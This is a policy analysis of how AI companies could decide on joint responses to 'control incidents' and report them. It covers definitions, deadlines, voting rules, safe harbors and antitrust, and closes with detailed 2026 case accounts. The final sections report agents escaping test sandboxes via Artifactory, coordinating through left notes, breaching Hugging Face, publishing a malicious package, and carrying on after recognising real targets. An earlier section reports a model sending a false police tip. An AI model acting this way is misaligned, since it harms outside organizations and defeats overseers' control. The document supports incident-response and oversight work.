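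The task force's "immediately" is the fastest deadline on offer, but also the vaguest. It could mean when an engineer first suspects a problem or when the company's lawyers have confirmed it. The task force's statement also isn't law, and companies can't comply consistently until they know what counts as an incident. An activation rule should state a time limit and when it starts, such as "within four hours of finding evidence that an agent has reached an outside system".

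The day after Michael's appointment, three agencies published the ten voluntary practices that define a control incident. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which companies test models. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

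### Control incidents and near misses

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. But an agent could also cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making a payment or moving a machine without authorization.

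A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The distinction therefore depends on whether the agent compromised a control, not on whether anyone suffered harm. An agent's escape from a test environment is probably an incident even if the agent does nothing else. If engineers close an open route to the internet after the agent finds it but before the agent gets out, the event is probably a near miss.

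Other definitions are much broader. An opinion article in Independent Australia would count any case in which an AI system contributes to a dangerous, unfair or materially incorrect outcome and a person, a safeguard or luck prevents the full harm. One of its examples is a customer-service worker who catches made-up advice before it reaches a vulnerable person. Such cases are worth recording, but thousands may happen every day, and companies could not alert one another to each one.

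Even the agencies describe control incidents inconsistently. The formal definition includes events with no effect outside the company, but when NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent switched off its own logging in a sealed test, that could count as an incident under the formal definition but not under the NSA's summary. Companies using different versions would send different numbers of reports, so comparing their totals would be misleading.

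Three of the ten practices deal with reporting: developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for companies to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. Under a separate practice, companies should set up their own channels for reports from outsiders, so that a victim can warn the developer whose agent attacked it.

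These channels could make a joint response easier, because an agency that hears from several companies can notice that they have the same problem. Coordinating with affected parties also goes further than reporting. But a competitor that has the same flaw and hasn't yet had an incident isn't obviously an affected party, even though it would benefit most from a warning.

The guidance also says companies should write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, with some of the response automated, and agree on severity scores in advance. A joint rule could use both ideas, but at present each company would do this for itself, and the agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. The responsibilities of different companies also remain unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists information sharing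 and clearer coordination among developers, deployers and users as remaining tasks.

Sometimes the victim, rather than the developer, would have to report the incident. A federal rule for critical infrastructure would give operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022. The rule was still waiting for White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, a power company attacked by an AI agent may have no duty under this law to tell the federal government.

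### When the deadline starts

A short reporting deadline is of limited use if it starts only when the company notices the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, so the longest delay came before it knew there was anything to report. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish several time periods.

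Australia had a similar experience with a more sensitive system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if the damage was small, the government had good reason to object, because it could not check the damage for itself for three months.

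California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and the Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of it. Suppose one developer searches its logs every day and another every 90 days. If both take the full 15 days after discovery, both meet California's deadline, but the first reports within 16 days of an incident and the second may take 105. The slower company also gains an advantage, because it has fewer incidents to explain at any given time.

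A joint-response rule should therefore set how often companies must check for incidents and how quickly they must report them. Searching logs for signs that an agent reached an outside system is a reasonable first step, because companies can automate much of it. They also need to tell the affected organization at the same time as the authority, because the organization may be able to cancel a credential or preserve evidence that the AI company cannot reach.

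### Singapore's proposal

At a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the international reporting pilot mentioned earlier. AsiaOne reports that Wong compared the pilot to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then test secure ways to exchange it before considering a wider system.

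Wong also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models encounter failures too. A pilot that accepted reports from users could catch problems a developer has missed or not disclosed. It might also have shortened Australia's wait if another country had seen signs of the same agent, though nobody has shown that one did.

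Companies would benefit most from the proposal's shared categories. If California, the EU and Singapore classified the same event the same way, a developer could write one report and send it to all three, and authorities could count matching incidents across borders. But the proposal is about learning and prevention, so countries would need a separate agreement on who contacts developers, and how fast, if a reported incident may still be happening.

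### When the public interest justifies a joint response

The law does not yet require companies to act together, so they would have to write the public interest into their own rule. The economic argument for doing so is strong. In the earlier sandbox example, none of the four providers had a financial reason to join a response that was worthwhile overall, because customers and the public would bear most of the losses. Under a public-interest criterion, the people deciding would have to count those losses too.

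Risk to life or essential services is the easiest part of such a criterion to apply. An engineer can often find out within hours whether a faulty system handles emergency calls, hospital messages, power, water or payments, and whether the operator has a backup. The backup matters because a model failure that is only inconvenient for a hospital that can return to sorting messages by hand could endanger patients if the hospital has cut the staff who used to do that work.

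Companies should also consider whether a warning would let the people at risk protect themselves. A software developer who learns that a publishing token was stolen can cancel it, so an alert and a clear public notice may be enough. But a patient cannot remove their records from a breached government portal, and a child whose photo appears in an image generator's output cannot stop other people from copying it. In these cases, the organizations that control the systems have to act because nobody else can.

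Neither condition justifies a joint response unless more than one organization controls part of the remedy. Many of the most upsetting incidents do not meet this requirement. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm endangers the life of someone who may be unable to protect themselves, but usually only its provider can change it. The provider should act at once, and competitors can do little besides check their own products.

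The following invented cases show how the three conditions work together.

| Case | Life or essential service at risk | People at risk can protect themselves | Several organizations needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's update breaks a hospital's message sorting | Yes | No | No | One company, at once |
| A flaw in a shared tool lets agents at three providers change water-treatment settings | Yes | No | Yes | Joint response |
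| The same tool exposes game scores at three providers | No | Mostly | Yes | Alert |
| A famous chatbot insults a politician | No | Yes | No | None |

In the water-treatment case, the companies should act even if an attack is unlikely, because the possible harm is severe and residents have no practical way to avoid it. They should not wait for confirmed injuries, although several kinds of incident count under SB 53 only after a confirmed injury.

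The public interest can also require an explanation once the danger is over. If three companies and a supplier each give a different account of the same failure, customers cannot tell whether it is safe to use the tool again. A joint statement can list the affected versions, the dates and the available fixes. Each company should remain free to correct the statement, so that it doesn't become a way to agree on a flattering story.

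### Public pressure is weak evidence

The public reacted quickly to the Hugging Face breach. In July, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman were among those who urged the company to disclose more. Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI replied on July 24 that it would publish a technical report after a review, but gave no date, according to Forlini.

A coalition led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also wrote to the Trump administration. The group wanted an independent investigation into how the breach occurred and whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. It called the breach a clear "warning shot". In a separate letter, more than 1,000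 employees of leading AI companies called for slower AI development, Mission Local reports.

This pressure was useful because California's law had not required OpenAI to disclose anything. In late August the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a report on the breach, though the letters may not have prompted it. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A legal investigation might not have accepted those limits.

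But most of the demands were for an explanation from one company. OpenAI did not need Google's help to publish a transcript, and a government investigation would not have required competitors to contain anything. The employees' letter called for a change across the industry, but slowing AI development is a long-term policy, not a response to one incident. Even an intense public reaction can therefore be irrelevant to whether several companies should start a joint response that day.

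The more basic objection is that public attention depends on publicity, which is a poor measure of danger. Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public did not learn of it until Reuters linked the incident to OpenAI months later. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. If publicity triggered joint responses, a company that disclosed its mistakes would face more disruption than one that kept quiet.

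Publicity can also exaggerate a danger. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, recounts a rumor among congressional staff that Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model were marketing. Thallam does not claim to know whether the warnings were true, and points out that outsiders can neither prove nor refute such claims in advance. Thallam attributes the summer's break-ins to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people running them, and argues that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures.

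A faulty test environment can let a capable model do real damage, so this explanation doesn't make the break-ins harmless. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. But the explanation does change what a response should contain. If the cause is a badly configured test, companies should check their own configurations, and a public debate about machine rebellion may distract them from doing so.

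Heavy news coverage can justify an alert without justifying a joint response. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of 20,000 unusual episodes are real industry-wide events. Assume also that 10% of the real events and 2% of the others receive heavy coverage. The press would then heavily cover 2 real events and about 400 others, so a heavily covered episode would have about a 0.5% chance of being real. That is five times the 0.1% chance for all unusual episodes and enough for an alert under the earlier figures, but well below the 3.1% needed for a joint response.

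The other 18 real events would get little coverage. An incident without heavy coverage would still have about a 0.09% chance of being industry-wide, almost the same as before anyone checked the news. Companies can reasonably look at an incident again because of a public outcry, but they should never stop looking because there wasn't one.

If journalists, victims or researchers ask for a joint response and the companies decide against one, they can publish a short explanation of which condition the incident did not meet. Outsiders who know of a second affected company could then point out the mistake. Replying publicly also makes it harder for companies to dismiss a serious warning merely because it came from a critic.

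## Who sees the evidence, who decides and when the response ends

Companies can apply an activation rule only to incidents they know about, and in 2026 they often found out months late. The people who had the evidence had either not looked at it or not realized what it meant.

### Three partial views

AI developers usually have the first evidence of an incident because they keep the logs of what their models did, but someone has to read those logs and raise the alarm. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, cites OpenAI's admission that in late May one of its teams noticed its models communicating without authorization. Nobody escalated this, and almost two months passed before OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

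Outsiders suffer the harm but may not notice it or know where it came from. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests, the first in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the three companies discovered the break-ins until late July.

Nobody routinely sees the records of several AI companies together. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, prompted by its competitor OpenAI's public announcement two days earlier. Anthropic says it also stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. Casar writes that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, which is harsh but consistent with the dates.

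A sensible criterion can easily fail under these conditions. Take the threshold suggested earlier, "two or more providers within 72 hours". Suppose a faulty tool affects two providers on the same day, and each notices after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 days. The chance that they notice within three days of each other is

1 − (87/90)² ≈ 6.6%

If the 72 hours apply to when companies discover incidents, the rule will miss this case 93% of the time, even though it is the kind of case the rule is meant to catch. Applying them to when the incidents happened solves the matching problem, but nobody can make the match until the slower company has looked, which takes 60 days on average. If both companies search their logs every week, that average falls to less than five days.

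### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

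ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates that matter for an activation rule:

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model sends the tip | July 18 | |
| Detection: Anthropic finds it | September 28 | 72 |
| Notice: Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 9 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip. If Anthropic had been required to report it within 24 hours of finding it, the police would have known eight days sooner. An effective weekly search of the logs would have found it at least 65 days sooner.

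The police had the tip in the website's records all along, but it was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Nothing in its wording showed that a model had written it, so the department had no reason to complain to anyone, and only Anthropic could connect the tip to its own test.

This incident did not need a joint response, since one company ran the test and could stop it, but an alert would still have been useful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behavior in other tests, including models that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. A competitor running agents on live web pages would also have wanted to know on September 28, because its own instructions may well have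 had the same gap.

### Four ways to decide

Once someone has the evidence, the companies need a way to decide whether to activate a joint response. They could let any member activate it, hold a vote, hire a neutral secretariat to make the decision or leave it to a government body.

| Who decides | Speed | False alarms | Risk of capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | Minutes | Many | Low, though a member could use it to slow rivals | Weak, if one company can make others stop work |
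| A vote | Hours or days | Few | High, because members judge their own costs | Good among members, weaker with the public |
| A secretariat | Hours, with staff on call | Depends on its expertise | Depends on who pays it and who can dismiss its staff | Moderate |
| A government body | Probably days, unless officials can act alone | Depends on its expertise | Industry lobbying and political pressure | Strongest, if a law authorizes it |

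The number of members who must agree makes a large difference. Suppose six companies look at the same evidence and their errors are independent. Each recognizes a real industry-wide event 70% of the time and mistakes an unimportant event for a real one 10% of the time.

| Members that must agree | Real events activated | Unimportant events activated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 2 of 6 | 99% | 11% |
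| 3 of 6 | 93% | 1.6% |
| 4 of 6 | 74% | 0.1% |

A majority vote would miss about a quarter of real events. If two of the six members always vote no to protect their own schedules, a rule requiring four votes would trigger a response to only 24% of real events, while a rule requiring two would still trigger a response to 92%. I would not rely on a majority vote when every company voting has to stop work if it passes.

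Requiring two members is a problem when only one has the evidence, but a secretariat can act as the second. One member could send an alert alone, and a full response would start once another member or the secretariat had confirmed the facts. Companies can decide quickly, as the terrorism forum's board of member companies did when it activated its protocol less than two and a half hours after the Buffalo shooting began. But the board had a video to look at, while AI companies may have only a competitor's description of its logs.

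In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) gives diagnosis and decision-making to different groups. Independent experts establish what the model did, whether it does so reliably and how far the problem could spread. Accountable officials then decide what burdens society should accept, such as losing access to a model, and record who decided and on what basis. Xiyue presents this as an early proposal and invites criticism. Its timetable brings officials in on the second day, which is late if failures spread quickly. The division still makes sense where the public bears most of the losses. Companies could start the response themselves, and a government body could later extend it or order a company that had refused to join to take part.

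### From finders to defenders

In 2024, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an early design for getting evidence to people who can act on it. It adapts the disclosure process for software flaws to dangerous model capabilities, and has three roles:

1. A finder, such as a developer's test team or an outside researcher, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and reports it.
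2. A coordinator inside the US government receives the reports and passes on the important ones.
3. Defenders, which are mainly government agencies grouped by type of threat, analyze the report and respond before the public learns of the capability.

In this design, AI developers can reduce the immediate risk, and the firms that rent out computing power can tighten security, keep records and check compliance. In one of the paper's worked examples, a model turns out, before its release, to be good at hacking, so the government and developers use it to protect critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing later did something similar without the government coordinator.

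Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, a problem that remains unsolved. Some companies may then report everything because they fear liability, while others may report nothing because they doubt that legal protections cover them. The design also relied partly on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that the government has since revoked.

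*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) extends the design with ideas from bank supervision. Before 2008, regulators mostly checked banks one at a time and missed risks building up across all of them. Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same weakness, and focuses on models that companies use internally, where the most capable versions often appear first.

The coordinator in Mehta's system sorts reports by how much a model could affect, whether a compromise is confirmed, and whether several companies show the same signs. It might act, for example, when the same type of jailbreak works on models from two or more companies within a reporting period. It would also track what the companies share, such as base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites and outside tools. Reports then go to one of four groups of defenders, which handle cyber threats, biological and chemical threats,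 loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has a plan ready, and staff from AI companies step aside when a report concerns their employer.

Of the proposals, this one best addresses the problem that nobody sees several companies at once. The two-company signal would need to be stricter, because two cases of a common problem can easily occur by coincidence, as the earlier calculations showed. Mehta also admits that bank supervisors took decades to build the reporting systems that such comparisons require.

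A second part of the system sets safeguards according to a score:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, with A and R both between 0 and 1. A model with A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 0.4 × C. A model with the same C and A that runs in a closed test, with R = 0.01, scores 0.008 × C, which is fifty times lower.

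The summer's break-ins expose a weakness in this score. Anthropic's models were supposed to be offline, so their reach would have looked close to zero, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Mehta sets a minimum value for R and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, but that doesn't help if nobody knows the reach has changed.

Mehta also takes seriously the danger of a powerful coordinator. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to models or punish firms that had fallen out of favor. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, and an expiry date after which the system ends unless lawmakers renew it. Officials would also have to wait before taking jobs at AI companies, to reduce the risk of industry capture.

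In Mehta's illustration, reports first go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers US export controls, while the government's AI testing center, CAISI, evaluates them. Neither agency has the power to require incident reports. Companies may also hesitate to share information with an export-control agency after the government imposed such controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes. The system is untested, and Mehta proposes exercises to measure how long it takes to sort a report and act on it.

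### Filing plans in advance

Even companies that have the same evidence may not know what the others will do. Mengesha wants them to use the registry of "if-then" plans described earlier to disclose which warning would make them act and how they would get from that warning to an action.

An independent panel with rotating members would write a set of scenarios, such as a psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. Each participant would file a standardized plan for each scenario, including the resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios needed updating. Outsiders could see the scenarios, but the plans might stay restricted.

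Comparing plans can reveal problems that nobody would find in a single plan. Suppose one company plans to pause tests if a competitor pauses, and the competitor plans to pause if the first company does. Both plans look responsible, but neither company would ever pause first. Or a developer's plan may rely on a cloud provider's logs from the past 90 days, but the provider deletes its logs after 30.

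Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. These rewards encourage companies to take part, but also to file impressive plans that they can't carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this risk, and warns that companies may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation or lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. Regular exercises are the best check, because they test whether a company that promises to answer within an hour actually does.

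A basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Mengesha would start with a few companies or countries and make sure their procedures could later work together. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could begin with the shared sandbox.

### Why nobody raises the alarm

Suppose a joint response is worth 10 to each of six companies, but the company that raises the alarm loses 15 because of lawsuits, bad publicity and attention from regulators. The group gains 6 × 10 − 15 = 45. The company that raises the alarm ends up with 10 − 15 = −5, so it is better off keeping quiet. Every company faces the same choice, so none of them raises the alarm.

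The figures are invented, but coming forward does have drawbacks for a company. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face break-in prompted a lawsuit against OpenAI. After Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, Casar demanded the logs and called the company's answers insufficient. Both reactions may be justified, but they could make other companies less willing to disclose their incidents.

A safe harbor is a legal protection for people who meet set conditions. If it cuts the caller's loss from 15 to 8, against a benefit of 10, the caller gains 2 overall and has a reason to speak up. When only one company has the evidence, any loss below 10 is low enough.

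If all six have it, each would rather let another company call and collect the full 10. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the standard solution, each company calls with a probability p at which calling and waiting are worth the same. With a cost of 8, calling is worth 2, and waiting is worth 10 times the chance that at least one of the other five calls. So

10 × [1 − (1 − p)⁵] = 2

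and p is about 4.4%. The chance that nobody calls is then 77%. If the cost falls to 2, the chance that nobody calls is still 14%. Real companies won't calculate this, but the temptation to wait is real, and a rule can remove it by requiring every company with the evidence to report it.

The other five companies could also change the caller's decision by paying it slightly more than 1 each, which would cover its shortfall of 5. Alternatively, the agreement could penalize companies for hiding incidents. If a hidden incident has a 25% chance of coming out, a penalty of more than 20 would make calling the better choice.

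The main objection to safe harbors is that they may protect negligence. A company that knows it can escape liability by reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it. But suppose that 9 of the caller's loss of 15 is compensation and fines for the harm itself, and the other 6 is the extra cost of reporting it, such as a plaintiff using the company's own warning against it. A safe harbor that removes only the 6 leaves a cost of 9, which is below 10, so the company has a reason to call and still pays for its negligence.

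US aviation has long used a limited protection of this kind. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. An AI version could exclude recklessness and late reports, and it should leave victims free to sue using other evidence.

### What competition law allows

A company willing to raise the alarm still has to talk to its rivals, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The risk depends on the step:

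| Step in a joint response | Main concern | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a flaw | Revealing product plans | Share only the component, the version and the fix |
| Releasing a fix on the same day | Low, if it covers only the fix | Keep product launches out of the discussion |
| Stopping the same tests | An agreement to limit output | Cover only the affected tests, with an end date |
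| Dropping a supplier | A boycott | Share the facts and let each company decide alone |

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security warns that a coordinated delay could resemble a limit on output and fall into the stricter category. It adds that public safety arguments do not fare well even in the more flexible one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefits can be demonstrated.

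Companies sharing information to counter adversarial distillation were unsure what they could lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Meserole told Congress that antitrust worries had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures. This is a serious limit, because the purpose of a joint response is to counter a threat together.

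Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines, which dated from 2000. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

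Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information on cyber threats. A year later, Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The exemption may help when the problem is an ordinary software flaw, such as a hole in a shared sandbox, but according to Just Security it does not cover the newer risks from AI models. Companies also need to check that the exemption is in force, because Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in 2025.

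The bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced on July 23 would protect information sharing and also coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI, which would probably include a joint halt to dangerous tests. The delay would have to address one of six listed risks, including a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if challenged, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risk. A court could still stop a delay that was likely to make the danger worse. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers had worked on an earlier version of the idea. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

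Many people distrust the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of firms that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a harsher response from the administration to the request for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. These criticisms apply much more strongly to an open-ended agreement to slow development, which could protect the leading companies from competition, than to stopping one kind of test for a week while a supplier writes a patch.

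The companies may not need a new federal law to respond jointly. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that a state government could authorize such work. Under long-standing court decisions, the state would generally have to adopt a clear policy and actively supervise what the companies do, so it would need officials ready to act during an incident. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law is enough.

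The EU has no special exemption for AI safety cooperation. Its general rule bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring benefits, pass a fair share of them to consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and a mistake can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission can move quickly in a crisis. In April 2020 it gave drug makers written assurance that they could coordinate supplies of scarce hospital medicines. AI companies could ask in advance for similar assurance about a defined set of emergency steps.

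### Liability and confidentiality

An antitrust exemption would not settle who pays for the harm. A warning can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that sent it, and the company that receives it can no longer claim that it did not know about the flaw. Some lawyers may therefore prefer not to receive warnings, so a safe harbor should give recipients a short period to check and repair their systems.

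Stricter EU product liability rules are due to apply from December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. The rules cover harm to individuals, including death, injury and damage to property, so a business that loses money because of an agent's attack would usually need another legal basis for its claim.

Confidentiality can prevent companies from matching incidents. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names from the public is reasonable, but a competitor whose agent reached the same website could not tell that the two incidents were connected. A secretariat could hold the names and tell the companies only that there was a match. It would not need model weights or customers' conversations, and Mehta's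 reporting format leaves both out.

### When to stand down

A stand-down ends a joint response or lowers its level. Four tests are useful in deciding when to stand down: the spread has stopped, every affected organization has a confirmed fix, the evidence is safe, and someone is assigned to review what happened.

A period without new cases shows that the spread has stopped only if people would have noticed any new case by the end of it. WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest usual time between infection and symptoms. AI companies could similarly wait twice the longest usual delay between a case occurring and someone detecting it. That would be two weeks with effective weekly log searches, or almost five months if detection could take 72 days, as it did in Philadelphia. Companies therefore have to search quickly if they want to resume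 work quickly. In a cascade, they also need to confirm that every stolen credential has been canceled.

Each affected organization has to confirm its own fix. If ten organizations each have a 95% chance of having repaired the flaw properly, the chance that all ten have done so is only about 60%. According to Casar, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. Waiting for validation is a good condition for one company, but in a joint response someone outside each company should also check the result. Xiyue similarly argues that a developer should not certify its own account of an incident.

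Anthropic's changes after the break-ins are examples of what an independent tester could check. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent evaluations and found several faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though none had led to an outside compromise. A tester could try to trigger the alert and confirm that the settings had been corrected.

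Evidence is easiest to lose during repairs, when engineers wipe servers and replace software. Xiyue would secure the logs, model versions and full sequence of prompts and outputs in the first six hours, before anyone settles on an explanation. At the end of the response, each company should confirm that it still has these records and suspend automatic deletion until the review is over.

The review needs a named leader, a deadline and access to records from all the companies. Its scope matters too. For example, the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation. The final report should include any disagreement among the investigators.

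The tests don't all have to pass on the same day. A pause in testing is expensive and legally risky, so it should end on a fixed date unless the people in charge renew it. The duty to keep evidence, however, should continue until someone ends it. If one small organization still has no fix, the companies could disconnect it from the shared system, downgrade the response to an alert only, and go back to work.

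Companies should be able to reopen a joint response without repeating the whole activation process. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing files for an outside review by METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran a first check on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no other case as serious. A joint response that had ended after the July search would have had to reopen when the fourth break-in was found.

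## The 2026 test break-ins, run through the criteria

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The companies had no agreed rule for responding together, but they have since published enough dates to work out when such a rule would have applied.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and supplies software packages.

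OpenAI's technical report of August 26 traces the trouble back to May 8, when an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory during training. By May 26 other agents had succeeded, helped by notes that agents had left for one another in Artifactory. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

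Late on July 4 the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found the next day that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. They then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13, they used exposed credentials and other flaws to break into its live systems, where they ran commands on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several groups of servers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) cites the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200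 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators caution that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. A day later the two companies compared stolen credentials, found a match, and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

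### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records on Thursday, July 23. By Friday it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, and tried to contact the three victims, but reached only two. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews.

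In all three cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognized that the system was real and carried on.
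- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the registry PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth case on September 9 and also attributes it to a misconfiguration. It happened in January, so Claude had broken into a real organization about six months before Anthropic noticed any of the incidents.

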